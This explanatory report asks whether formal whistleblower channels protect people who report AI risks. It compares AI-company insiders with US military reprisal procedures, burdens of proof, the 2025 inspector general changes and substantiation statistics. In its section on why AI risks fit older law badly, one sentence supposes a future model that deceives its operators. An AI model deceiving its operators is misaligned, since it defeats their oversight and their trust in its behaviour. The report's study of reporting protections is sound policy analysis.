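# Do formal channels for raising concerns protect those who report AI risks?

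## What is a formal reporting channel, and what would it mean for one to protect people?

A formal reporting channel is a route that an organisation or a law has set up for raising concerns, with a named recipient and a procedure. Examples include a company hotline to the compliance office and a government office that takes reports from employees of private firms. Whoever runs the channel usually promises that nobody will suffer for using it.

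An employee of an AI company might need a formal reporting channel when, say, a safety test shows that a model gives real help with building a weapon and the managers intend to release it anyway. The employee can report inside the company, go to an authority, go public, resign or stay silent. In February 2026, Axios's *AI+* (2026) described AI experts quitting in protest or airing their worries publicly. Staying silent leaves no record, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists reasons staff might censor themselves, including confidentiality agreements and the rewards that everyone shares when a model ships or the company's value rises. Employees who speak up may also lose their jobs. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI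 said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

People often try more than one of these options. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger, usually from the inside) across 15 industries. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it.

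A formal reporting channel should get the danger dealt with and keep the person who reported it from harm, but it can do one and fail at the other. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, documented six named people from AI and big technology companies in *New AIWI Resource*. All six tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed in every case. Yet Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, still has no job, despite winning two legal cases and about £10,000. Six publicised cases are not a representative sample, and because all six people also went outside the company, little of the change can be credited to the internal channels. The opposite failure, which attracts less attention, occurs when a company thanks the employee and leaves their career alone but releases the model unaltered.

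Would-be reporters seem to worry separately about retaliation and about whether anyone will act. Beri and Baker found the first worry in at least 13 of their 30 cases and the second in at least 12. Both numbers could be much higher, because the evidence was unclear in about a dozen cases for each. The sample also includes only people who eventually spoke up, so it leaves out anyone whom these fears silenced for good.

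### The basic terms, in one case

*Raiszadeh v. DHS* (2026) concerns an employee of the US Department of Homeland Security who told the department's inspector general about an unsecured safe. An inspector general investigates misconduct inside a government body and has some legal independence from its management. Raiszadeh received a negative performance rating and then a notice of dismissal, and she resigned before the dismissal took effect. In 2011 she filed a complaint alleging that both were punishment for her report.

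A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from punishment because of its content and its recipient. In Raiszadeh's case, an administrative judge first held that she could not reasonably have believed her disclosure was protected, but the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such appeals from federal civilian staff, disagreed. In the armed forces, by contrast, the recipient alone can be enough. The Military Law Task Force (2026) reproduces an official example in which an airman drops into an inspector general's office just to chat about the weekend's big game. The chat is protected because it is a lawful communication with an inspector general.

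Reprisal, or retaliation, is an unfavourable action taken or threatened because of a protected disclosure. Raiszadeh alleged two reprisals, the rating and the dismissal. A Department of Defense directive also covers reprisals against service members who have only prepared to report or are suspected of reporting. It separately forbids restriction, which is preventing or trying to prevent a service member from lawfully communicating with Congress or an inspector general. If Raiszadeh had been a soldier, a superior who ordered her to stay away from the inspector general's office would have committed restriction even if her career never suffered.

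Protection also depends on what each side must prove. Preponderance of the evidence means that something is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, defined in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) as proof that produces "a firm belief" in the mind of whoever decides the case. A rule in the same code, *5 CFR 1209.7*, applies both standards to cases brought by federal civilian employees. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it affected the agency's decision. The agency can then win only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure.

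Raiszadeh met the employee's burden of proof, and the board sent the case back to the judge to decide whether the department could meet its own. If her supervisor had kept a file of missed deadlines from before she mentioned the safe, it might have shown that she was fairly likely to lose her job anyway, but that would not have been enough to meet the department's burden. The employer's burden is higher, which makes sense because the employer holds the files and knows its own reasons. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends the same two steps for AI companies.

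An investigating body substantiates an allegation when it finds that the evidence meets the applicable standard of proof. In a case like Raiszadeh's, investigators could substantiate the allegation about the safe and reject the one about reprisal, or the reverse. A substantiation rate is the number of substantiated cases divided by some total, so it depends heavily on which total is used. If an office closes 100 complaints, fully investigates 20 of them and substantiates 10, its rate is 10% of closed complaints but 50% of fully investigated ones.

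### Four tests

Whether a channel protects people breaks down into four tests: deterrence, recognition, restoration and resolution. All but resolution concern the reporter's own fate.

*Deterrence* is whether managers who might punish a reporter hold back. It is the hardest to observe, because a channel with no reprisal complaints may be safe, or people may be too afraid to use it. Ganz and Koch doubt that compensation alone deters large AI companies, which can budget for it. They recommend fines set as a share of revenue and criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate.

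*Recognition* is whether someone with authority identifies a reprisal as a reprisal when it happens. A dismissal the week after a report looks suspicious. But Ganz and Koch also count punitive transfers, reduced duties and withheld training as retaliation, and each of these can pass for ordinary management. One AI insider quoted by campaigners in *Call on AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using the official channel. Ganz and Koch propose that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer takes adverse action within 90 days of a report. That presumption would help much less against gradual sidelining than against sudden dismissal.

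*Restoration* concerns whether the person gets back what they lost in the reprisal. For a civil servant, that might mean the old post, a corrected rating and lost wages. An AI engineer can have more at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, which existing statutes do not explicitly cover. A foreign employee who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the United States, which makes it hard to pursue a claim.

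*Resolution* means that someone with the power to act examines the original concern and then either acts on it or gives reasons for not doing so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for how the US government might run a single AI project, distinguishes government dissent channels that mainly make leaders aware of a disagreement, with little obligation to respond, from those that aim to settle it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews a technical dissent, and the dissenter can appeal. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and sit outside the dissenter's chain of command. A concern can be resolved even if the employee who raised it turns out to be wrong.

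### Why look at soldiers and intelligence officers?

There is little public record of how AI companies' reporting channels perform. *Call on AI Companies* found in mid-2025 that no major AI company published data on how its internal channel performed. The US armed forces and intelligence agencies have run formal channels for decades, and they share with frontier AI companies three features that make reporting hard.

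Secrecy limits whom people can consult about a concern. An intelligence analyst cannot test a suspicion on a friend outside the agency, and an AI researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement is similarly restricted. Trade secret law adds further limits. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a federal statute gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret only when the disclosure is made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

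Hierarchy also matters because the person whose decision an employee questions may control that employee's promotion. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Why Military Whistleblowers Fear Reprisal* that hundreds of service members file reprisal complaints each year, and that most of these complaints are not substantiated.

Finally, people who report concerns have few other employers to turn to. A soldier can't move to another army in the same country. An AI researcher can choose among several frontier companies, but Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, and a reputation for making trouble can follow a researcher from one employer to the next.

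The comparison has limits, some of which leave AI employees worse off. An inspector general has some legal independence from the managers under investigation. As Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out, OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. Service members and intelligence employees also have their own protection statutes, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones.

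In other respects, the AI employee is better off than a soldier. Unlike a sergeant, a software engineer is free to resign. Private employees covered by a whistleblower statute can also typically sue or file a complaint with an agency to seek money or their old job. But Transformer noted that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and that dismissal could cost them large future payouts.

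According to the Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to the military's inspector general complaint process in 2025. Figures from earlier years may therefore not describe the current process.

The subject matter also differs, because an AI employee will often want to report something that has not happened yet. The official examples that the Military Law Task Force reproduces include complaints about things that had already happened to somebody, such as bullying and a denied promotion.

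### Why AI risks fit older whistleblower law badly

The core case for whistleblower law is an employee who reports an employer's lawbreaking to the authorities, but many AI risks involve no broken law. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model, with a little manipulation, can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester tells the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most of the relevant workforce, protects reports of legal violations, so it would not protect the tester unless the release broke some law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about a company that skips the steps in its own published safety policy, which may be alarming but still legal.

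The federal statute for civil servants and the Illinois statute for all employees reach further, protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California has since added protection for some reports of catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a substantial and specific danger from AI could be difficult to prove, because nobody can say in advance what form an AI risk will take or when it will arrive, and experts disagree about how large it is. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* is more optimistic, noting that courts have not required a looming catastrophe before an employee may speak. These views can both be right, because the size of the danger may be less of an obstacle than the requirement that it be "specific". A tester who believes that a model might deceive its operators at some later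 date cannot say who would be harmed or when.

Outsiders can rarely spot the problem because the test results are on company servers and the people who understand them work for the company. For many of those people, looking for dangers is part of their ordinary job. Ganz and Koch warn that when a safety researcher reports a danger, the employer may argue that the report was just assigned work and therefore not a protected disclosure.

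In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and that six signed anonymously. The letter followed the news that OpenAI had told departing staff they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The signatories argued that AI companies have only weak obligations to share information about risk with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because those protections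 focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other economic benefits. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support open criticism, as long as trade secrets were protected. And it would not retaliate against someone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risk after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

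The principle about going public is the contentious one. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. Ganz and Koch want strong protection but do not recommend legal protection for public disclosure in the United States, where they say such protection has no precedent.

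Of the four tests, the letter mostly addresses deterrence. The signatories asked companies to promise not to retaliate and to allow anonymous reports, so that managers would not know whom to punish. They did not ask companies to compensate anyone hurt by a broken promise or to require their boards to answer concerns.

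## How is a military reprisal complaint decided?

In 1988, Congress rewrote a federal law, now called the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, to prohibit retaliation against US service members who report concerns. The earlier version forbade anyone to stop them from contacting Congress but did not mention punishing them afterwards. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* show how Congress has widened the act since. At first it covered only reports to Congress or an inspector general. Congress added other official recipients in 1994 and everyone in the chain of command in 2004. In 2013 it extended protection to people whom a superior suspects of reporting.

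### Who and what the act covers

The act covers members of the armed forces, including cadets and reservists on federal orders. Civilian employees of the Defense Department fall under the civilian law that applied to Raiszadeh. According to the Government Accountability Project, the act protects National Guard members on federal active duty and when they train under state command with federal money, but not on missions that a state both orders and pays for.

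A service member may tell a member of Congress or an inspector general anything lawful, whatever the subject. Reports to other recipients have to concern something serious. Those recipients include the chain of command, military auditors and investigators, courts-martial, and offices that regulations designate, such as a safety office. The qualifying subjects are:

- a violation of law or regulation, including sexual assault, harassment and discrimination
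- gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- a threat by another service member or a federal employee to kill or seriously injure someone, or to damage property.

A report is protected if the reporter reasonably believes it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The reporter's motive does not matter. Reports made as part of someone's normal duties are also protected, so a commander cannot dismiss them as assigned work, as Ganz and Koch fear AI companies will do with such reports. But the act does not protect someone for telling a commander that a lawful policy is foolish, and it protects reporting an unlawful order much more clearly than refusing to carry it out.

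Reprisal can take many forms besides discharge or demotion. The Government Accountability Project's list of reprisals includes poor evaluations, reprimands, transfers, lost promotions or training, referral for a mental health evaluation, and a leader's failure to stop harassment they know is retaliatory. Opening an investigation to find charges against someone who reported a concern also counts, but civil servants generally can't claim reprisal until the agency acts on such an investigation.

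In a restriction case, investigators ask whether a superior's words or conduct would have deterred a reasonable service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general. A captain who tells his company to bring complaints to him before going to the inspector general may have committed restriction even if everyone ignores him. The ban covers only contact with those two, so ordering someone not to talk to the safety office would not be restriction.

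### From complaint to decision

In an invented case, Sergeant Marsh, an Army helicopter mechanic, tells an inspector general on 3 March that colleagues are signing off rotor inspections that nobody has done. On 24 March her company commander, Captain Doyle, takes away her place on a leadership course that she needs for promotion. Doyle says he did it because she was late for duty three times in January.

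Marsh has one year from learning of the lost place to file a reprisal complaint. In 2013, Congress extended that deadline from 60 days. An inspector general can excuse a late complaint for compelling reasons. A complaint of restriction has no deadline.

If she files with the Army's inspector general, that office must notify the Defense Department's inspector general within 30 days. The deadline is ten days if the complaint involves a senior official, sexual assault or known congressional interest. The Defense Department's inspector general can take the case or leave it with the Army.

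An investigator then has 60 days to decide whether the complaint deserves a full investigation. The investigator assumes Marsh's account is true and checks whether it contains the basic elements of reprisal. If one is missing, the Army can recommend closing the case, and the Defense Department's inspector general normally reviews that recommendation. The Army can close a case on its own if Marsh withdraws, files too late, stops responding or repeats an earlier complaint without new information.

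In a full investigation, the investigator collects personnel files and emails and interviews witnesses under oath, usually leaving Doyle until last. Marsh may bring a lawyer to her interview, but the lawyer cannot speak for her. The rules require the investigator to be structurally independent of both Marsh and Doyle. But GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted in 2022 that inspectors general inside the military services lack the statutory independence of other federal inspectors general. *Whistleblower Laws and the Military* quotes a response in which the Walk the Talk Foundation, an advocacy group, describes these offices as subordinate to the leaders they investigate.

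The Army's investigators have 150 days to send their report to the Defense Department's inspector general, whose approval it needs. If the case is still open after 180 days, they must send Marsh, the Secretary of the Army and the Secretary of Defense a notice of their progress and estimated completion date, then another every 180 days until they finish. The notices do not force anyone to finish, and investigations routinely overrun. If the investigators make a preliminary finding of reprisal and Marsh is suffering immediate hardship, they must tell the Secretary of the Army, who can help her before the final report.

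The Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, makes the final decision on remedy and discipline, not Marsh's commanders. The secretary has 30 days to do so after receiving the report. Until 2016 the secretary also decided whether reprisal had occurred, but Congress gave that decision to the inspector general, so the secretary can no longer simply reject a finding. Once an inspector general finds reprisal, the secretary must order whatever is needed to correct the record. The secretary still decides whether to discipline anyone, and must explain a decision not to act. Separately, a court-martial can convict someone of retaliation under military criminal law, with a maximum sentence of three years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge.

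### The four questions

*Did Marsh make a protected communication?* She did, regardless of what she said, because she spoke to an inspector general. If she had gone to the safety office instead, she would have needed to reasonably believe that the missing inspections broke regulations or endangered crews, and she would probably have met that test.

*Did she suffer an unfavourable action?* Doyle withheld training that she had already secured, and withholding something favourable counts.

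*Did Doyle know about the complaint?* He says he did not, but a suspicion that Marsh had made one is enough. Suppose the investigator finds a message that a lieutenant sent Doyle on 10 March, saying that somebody had gone to the inspector general about the rotors. Marsh had complained about the same inspections at a meeting in February, so Doyle could easily have guessed who it was.

*Would Doyle have taken the course place away anyway?* Investigators look at the timing, the commander's stated reasons and the evidence for them, any motive to retaliate, and the treatment of comparable people who had not reported anything. The three-week gap favours Marsh, and so does the fact that another soldier who was late just as often kept his place. But Doyle has attendance records from January, and he had warned Marsh in writing before she reported anything. If the investigator concludes that there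 is a 60% chance Doyle would have removed her anyway, the complaint fails, even if the investigator also believes that he was angry about her report.

### The burden of proof

Investigators decide all four questions by a preponderance of the evidence. The Government Accountability Project puts the burden of proof on the service member throughout, though in its guide it also says the service must prove by a preponderance that it would have acted anyway. The two descriptions lead to different results only when the evidence on that last question is evenly balanced. Either way, the service never has to meet a higher standard than Marsh does.

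A civilian with Marsh's evidence would probably win. Doyle's knowledge and the three-week gap could be enough to show that her report was a contributing factor, and the agency would then need clear and convincing evidence for its explanation. Courts have not fixed a percentage for that standard, but the Government Accountability Project cites an estimate of 70–80% certainty. The investigator is only 60% certain. So a soldier loses a case that a civilian would win when the commander's innocent explanation is more likely than not but well short of certain.

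Civilian employees can also rely on precedent. GAO observed in 2003, as quoted by the Government Accountability Project, that civilian decisions draw on case law, while military inspectors general decide each allegation without established guidance from similar cases. A lawyer can therefore tell a civilian much more about her chances than Marsh could learn about hers.

Congress has considered changing the military rule. In June 2026, Garcia, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, proposed adding the civilian test to the annual defence authorisation bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Garcia, 2026). The act still contained no such test at the time, and the U.S. Code's notes record no substantive amendment since 2016. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed the bill for fiscal year 2027. Soldiers would get the civilian standard only if the bill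 became law with Garcia's text or something similar.

The main argument for the civilian rule is that the employer controls the evidence. A federal appeals court justified the high civilian burden by saying that "the agency controls most of the cards". A soldier is at least as badly placed as a civilian employee. POGO told Congress in 2016 that the military burden of proof was one cause of low substantiation rates. GAO's 2003 review of National Guard cases is consistent with that. In most of the reprisal allegations it examined, managers had satisfied an inspector general that they would have done the same thing without the disclosure. The last of the four questions is therefore very important in practice, although the review doesn't show how many of those managers were telling the truth.

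There is a reasonable case for the military rule as well. Marsh does not have to find Doyle's messages herself, because an inspector general can collect documents and question witnesses under oath. Commanders also have to move and discipline people quickly, and a heavy burden might make them reluctant to act against a poor performer who had once filed a report. A finding of reprisal is also a finding that Doyle broke the law, which could end his career. Under the civilian test, an investigator could make that finding even if she thought it more likely than not that he would have done the same thing anyway.

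Fairness to Doyle is a good reason to demand strong proof before punishing him, but a much weaker reason to deny Marsh her place on the course. Congress could apply the civilian test to her record and a stricter test to his discipline, which would largely answer this objection.

### Correction boards and courts

Whether or not an inspector general finds reprisal, Marsh can apply to the Army's Board for Correction of Military Records. Each military department has such a board, through which its secretary can correct any military record to fix an error or remove an injustice. For Marsh, that could mean deleting Doyle's written warning or having a special board consider her for promotion. Other applicants might recover a rank, a post or back pay.

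If the inspector general finds in Marsh's favour, the secretary is supposed to refer the report to the board, but the Government Accountability Project warns that service members usually have to apply to the board themselves. The board must review the report and may ask for more evidence or hold a hearing, though it rarely does either. If Marsh has no final decision after 180 days, the law treats her application as denied. She can then ask the Secretary of Defense to review the case, but secretaries usually defer to the earlier decisions.

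Marsh cannot sue Doyle or the Army under the act. A federal appeals court held in *Acquisto v. United States* (1995) that the act gives service members no right to sue. She can ask a federal court to review the correction board's decision, but the judge would only consider whether the board acted lawfully and reasonably, not decide anew whether Doyle retaliated. Raiszadeh, as a civilian, could take her reprisal claim directly to an administrative judge.

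### The changes that Hegseth ordered in 2025

In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the military's equal opportunity programmes, which handle discrimination and harassment complaints. He argued that the complaint system was unfair to the people it investigated. Joint Base San Antonio reported his view that unverified complaints end careers, because an officer under investigation cannot be promoted, take command or move to a new post. That June the Army announced its own reviews of whether complaints were credible, according to Task & Purpose.

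On 30 September 2025, Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that the inspector general process had been "weaponized", putting "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". His order to the military services appears in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The main instructions are:

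- Within seven duty days of receiving a complaint, assess its credibility and either close it or open an investigation.
- Investigate only complaints that meet a "credible-evidence standard".
- Treat as non-credible any complaint filed more than a year after the alleged event, unless there is compelling new evidence, and any repeat complaint without new facts.
- Send written updates every 14 days to the complainant, the accused and the accused's commander.
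- Track people who repeatedly file complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or without credible evidence.
- Except in limited circumstances, do not let an open investigation alone block a promotion or assignment.

Hegseth also told the services to explore using AI, with human oversight, to classify and route complaints.

Some of these changes could help both complainants and the people they accuse. Supporters told Reuters reporters Ali and Stewart that people had used complaints to settle scores and stall promotions. An officer who has done nothing wrong can lose a promotion while a weak case drags on. Complainants would get updates on their cases every two weeks, and Hegseth ordered the services to report how long cases take and how many they substantiate.

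The seven-day screen is the most worrying change for someone like Marsh, who does not know that her best evidence, the message in Doyle's account, exists. Under the existing procedure, she has to describe a plausible reprisal, and an investigator can then look for evidence. If an inspector general asked for credible evidence within seven duty days, the case could close before anyone had looked for it. A US official told Ali and Stewart that assessing a complaint is labour-intensive and sometimes requires experts who are already overworked.

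The senior Democrats on the House oversight and armed services committees raised similar concerns in a November 2025 letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). They argued that the seven-day limit conflicts with the 60 days allowed for evaluating reprisal complaints. The two limits conflict less than they suggest, because 60 days is a maximum and an office can finish early. Their concern about fairness is stronger, because Hegseth did not say what happens to a complaint that an office cannot assess in seven days. They also warned that telling the accused about an investigation's next steps could help them pressure witnesses or destroy evidence. They said that leaving "frivolous" undefined while reminding people that false statements are a crime could frighten those who report honestly.

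The one-year rule may conflict with the act. Under the act, Marsh's year begins when she learns of the reprisal, but under Hegseth's order it begins with the alleged event. If Doyle had secretly blocked her promotion and she found out 14 months later, her complaint would be timely under the act but non-credible under the order. The act should prevail, because Hegseth ordered these changes only "as permitted by law". The 60-day evaluation period is less protected because it comes from a department instruction, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress.

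Hegseth's inspector general memo does not order the inspector general to identify everyone who complains, although AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that he had given such an order. A separate memo replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones in the military equal opportunity programme, where staff would know a complainant's name but keep it private. A service member who heard only the news reports might still reasonably conclude that anonymous complaints were no longer allowed. Andrew Bakaj, formerly of the Defense Department inspector general's office, told Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that the speech itself had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward".

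Hegseth's order told the military departments to work out changes to the reprisal procedure with the Defense Department's inspector general, so the procedure did not change immediately. That office was still upholding complaints in December 2025, when its *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2025) substantiated an allegation at the US Army War College. In early 2026, the Government Accountability Project still told service members that the older instruction, with its 60-day evaluation, governed the procedure. It also advised them to prepare for the new screens, because inspectors general had become more likely to close a vague or undocumented complaint at intake.

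## How often are military reprisal complaints upheld, and what follows?

Military inspectors general substantiate about 2% of the reprisal and restriction complaints they close, but a much larger share of those they fully investigate. One fact sheet from the Defense Department's inspector general lists 2,037 complaints received, 1,658 closed and 34 substantiated (2% of those closed), though it is uncertain which year it covers. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the same office completed 26 full investigations of its own and substantiated six, or 23%.

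### The newest figures

The Defense Department inspector general's latest separate figures for reprisal and restriction are from fiscal year 2025. They come from DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 and the *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months before. The office's newer report, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), covers October 2025 to March 2026. The office concluded 15 investigations in those months, but its published summary combines reprisal and restriction with misconduct by senior officials.

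| Period | Type of investigation | Closed | Substantiated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2025 | Reprisal | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| April–September 2025 | Restriction | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| October 2024–March 2025 | Reprisal | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| October 2024–March 2025 | Restriction | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Both | 26 | 6 | 23% |

The office substantiated three of 13 investigations in each half of the year. Besides soldiers, the reprisal figures cover civilian employees, contractors' staff, tenants of privatised military housing, and people paid from a base's own earnings, such as golf course revenue. The two reports do not give separate totals for these groups.

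The only reprisal finding from April to September 2025 concerned a contractor. A worker had told Honeywell officials about racist comments, neglected security duties, falsified time records and illegal drug activity. The inspector general found that Honeywell then directed its subcontractor to remove the worker from a defence contract.

Restriction cases always concern service members, and three of the six succeeded, compared with three of the 20 reprisal cases. Six cases are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a superior accused of restriction cannot win by showing that he would have done the same thing anyway. Many reprisal complaints fail because the superior shows this.

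A single document can also be evidence of restriction. At a Navy logistics centre in Pearl Harbor, a captain gave a lieutenant commander written instructions not to communicate with "other entities" about certain matters. The captain did not make clear that the officer could still contact Congress or an inspector general, and investigators held that this was restriction. In a case at Special Operations Command Pacific, they relied on an Air Force colonel's words, rank and dismissive manner towards an Army major who had concerns.

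Some failed reprisal complaints involved deaths or physical danger. One Navy captain had reported that the Navy mischaracterised what contributed to a SEAL candidate's death. The captain alleged that a rear admiral retaliated with a referral for punishment and an order to justify staying in the Navy. A lieutenant commander who had reported fuel leaks and misuse of government funds alleged that a Navy captain took several actions against her. The inspector general substantiated neither allegation. Of the 20 investigations that ended without a finding, 11 had at least one subject who was a colonel, a Navy captain, a civilian of similar grade or someone more senior.

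The office published five more reprisal reports between October 2025 and 3 September 2026, according to DoW OIG (2026). One is the War College case, in which a colonel and a civilian employee relieved a reserve colonel of duties at a seminar after the reservist had communicated with members of Congress. In another, a complainant at an Army aviation company in Indiana alleged that superiors discouraged her from speaking to a sexual assault response coordinator. The other three concern a contractor's employee in Indiana, the recreation directorate at Fort Irwin in California, and an Air Force golf course in Arizona, where a worker alleged that two people kept her off the work schedule for six weeks, reprimanded her and then fired her.

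All five are probably findings, because the office had substantiated all three reprisal and restriction cases on the list from fiscal year 2025. But it would be unsafe to count them all as findings, since the list mostly describes what people alleged rather than what investigators concluded.

### What each rate leaves out

The 2% rate is a share of all closed complaints, including those filed too late or withdrawn. Settled complaints also close without a finding, even if the complainant received money.

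Complaints that are still open do not count either. The fact sheet with 34 substantiated complaints shows 379 more complaints received than closed. Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data* reports almost equal numbers for fiscal year 2021, with 1,680 received and 1,676 closed. That year, the Defense Department's inspector general closed 23 investigations of its own and completed 857 oversight reviews, in which it checks the work of other inspectors general.

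The 23% rate leaves out the other inspectors general, who work inside the military services and the defence agencies and do most of the investigating. From April to September 2022, the Defense Department's office completed 10 investigations and oversaw 160 that other offices completed (DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* for that period). The table adds DoD OIG figures for the preceding six months and for the middle of 2021, and figures from DoD OIG (2019). All of these figures cover investigations of senior officials as well as reprisal and restriction cases.

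| Period | Defense Department IG | Service and agency IGs | Defense Department IG's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2022 | 10 | 160 | 6% |
| October 2021–March 2022 | 8 | 155 | 5% |
| April–September 2021 | 15 | 152 | 9% |
| April–September 2019 | 29 | 249 | 10% |

The 23% rate comes from an office that completes perhaps one in ten or twenty of all investigations. The office chooses which complaints to keep and which to leave with a military service, so its cases are not a random sample. It may keep the stronger complaints, or the ones about powerful people, who may be better at defending themselves.

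A rough estimate for the whole system is about 10%, which falls between the two rates. It assumes that the 34 substantiated complaints came from a year with about as many investigations as fiscal year 2022, when all the inspectors general together completed 333. If so, the rate for reprisal and restriction would be higher than 10%, because the 333 include an unknown number of investigations into other misconduct by senior officials. But the 34 may come from a year with far more or far fewer investigations.

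The chances of Sergeant Marsh, the invented helicopter mechanic whose commander took away her course place, depend on how far her complaint has got. When she files, she should estimate her chance of success at 2%, or perhaps higher if her evidence is unusually good. If an inspector general opens a full investigation, her chance becomes several times higher, though she is still more likely to lose than to win.

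### Delays, missing notices and unreliable records

GAO examined military reprisal investigations in 2012, 2015 and 2019. In 2012, it studied cases closed between fiscal year 2006 and the first half of fiscal year 2011. The auditors examined staffing at the Defense Department's reprisal office and compared each service's share of complaints with its size. They also checked how correction boards ruled on cases that inspectors general had substantiated.

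GAO's 2015 audit, *Military Whistleblower Protection*, examined a stratified sample of 124 cases closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014, sorting the cases into groups and drawing some from each. It found that investigations took 526 days on average, almost three times the department's 180-day limit. If Marsh had filed her complaint on 1 April, an average investigation would have ended on 9 September of the following year. By then the leadership course would be long over, and she might have missed more than one chance of promotion. Witnesses might also have moved to other bases or left the Army.

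GAO also found that inspectors general had failed to send the required 180-day notices in about half of the investigations closed in fiscal year 2013. Without that notice, a complainant can't tell whether her case is delayed, lost or dropped, and she can't plan around the delay, for example by applying to a correction board in the meantime.

GAO found serious problems with the records too. POGO's *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct* sets out several of them:

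- In 77% of the cases closed in fiscal year 2013, the Defense Department's inspector general uploaded key documents after closing the case.
- In 83% of the cases closed in fiscal year 2014, staff changed entries in the case database afterwards. The changes included the date of the complaint, the organisation that investigated it and the code for whether it had received a full investigation.
- Of the cases coded as fully investigated, 43% had not been.
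- The office had no record of 22% of the investigations by the military services.

In September 2013, managers told investigators to "stand down" from other work so that they could add records to closed cases. Some of this may have been an honest attempt to catch up on filing. But nobody can measure delays properly when staff have changed the dates on which complaints arrived, and the coding errors also distort the substantiation rate. If an office codes 100 cases as fully investigated and substantiates 10, its rate is 10%. If 43 of those cases never received a full investigation, the correct rate is 10 out of 57, or about 18%. The miscoding makes the office look more thorough than it was and less likely to uphold the complaints it fully investigated.

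By 2018 the delays were no shorter. GAO's 2019 audit assessed how well inspectors general had met their goals for speed and quality in fiscal year 2018, when the Defense Department's office received over 12,000 contacts from potential whistleblowers. About 85% of that office's investigations took longer than their goals allowed. According to Whistleblower Network News's coverage of the audit, the office closed 73 investigations in 2018, 60 into reprisal and 13 into senior officials. The average for military and contractor reprisal cases rose from 394 days in 2017 to 541 days in 2018. That is slightly longer than the 526 days in the 2015 audit, though the two averages cover different groups of complainants. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) had already found delays in civilian employees' cases too.

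GAO saw improvement in some areas in 2019, and the inspector general gave several reasons for the remaining delays. The average counts only finished cases, so an office that closes many very old cases will report a longer average that year, even if new complainants are getting faster answers. The single jump from 394 to 541 days is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it looks. The share of investigations over the time limit is stronger evidence of a problem, because 85% is too high for a few old cases to explain.

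GAO's 2019 audit also found weak limits on who could open case files. Some staff could see sensitive whistleblower records they did not need for their work. Even a sincere promise of confidentiality from an inspector general may be impossible to keep if many colleagues can read the file. A leak from Marsh's case file would have given Captain Doyle the name he otherwise had to guess. GAO said the Defense Department's office should work with the services to better protect confidentiality and address the delays.

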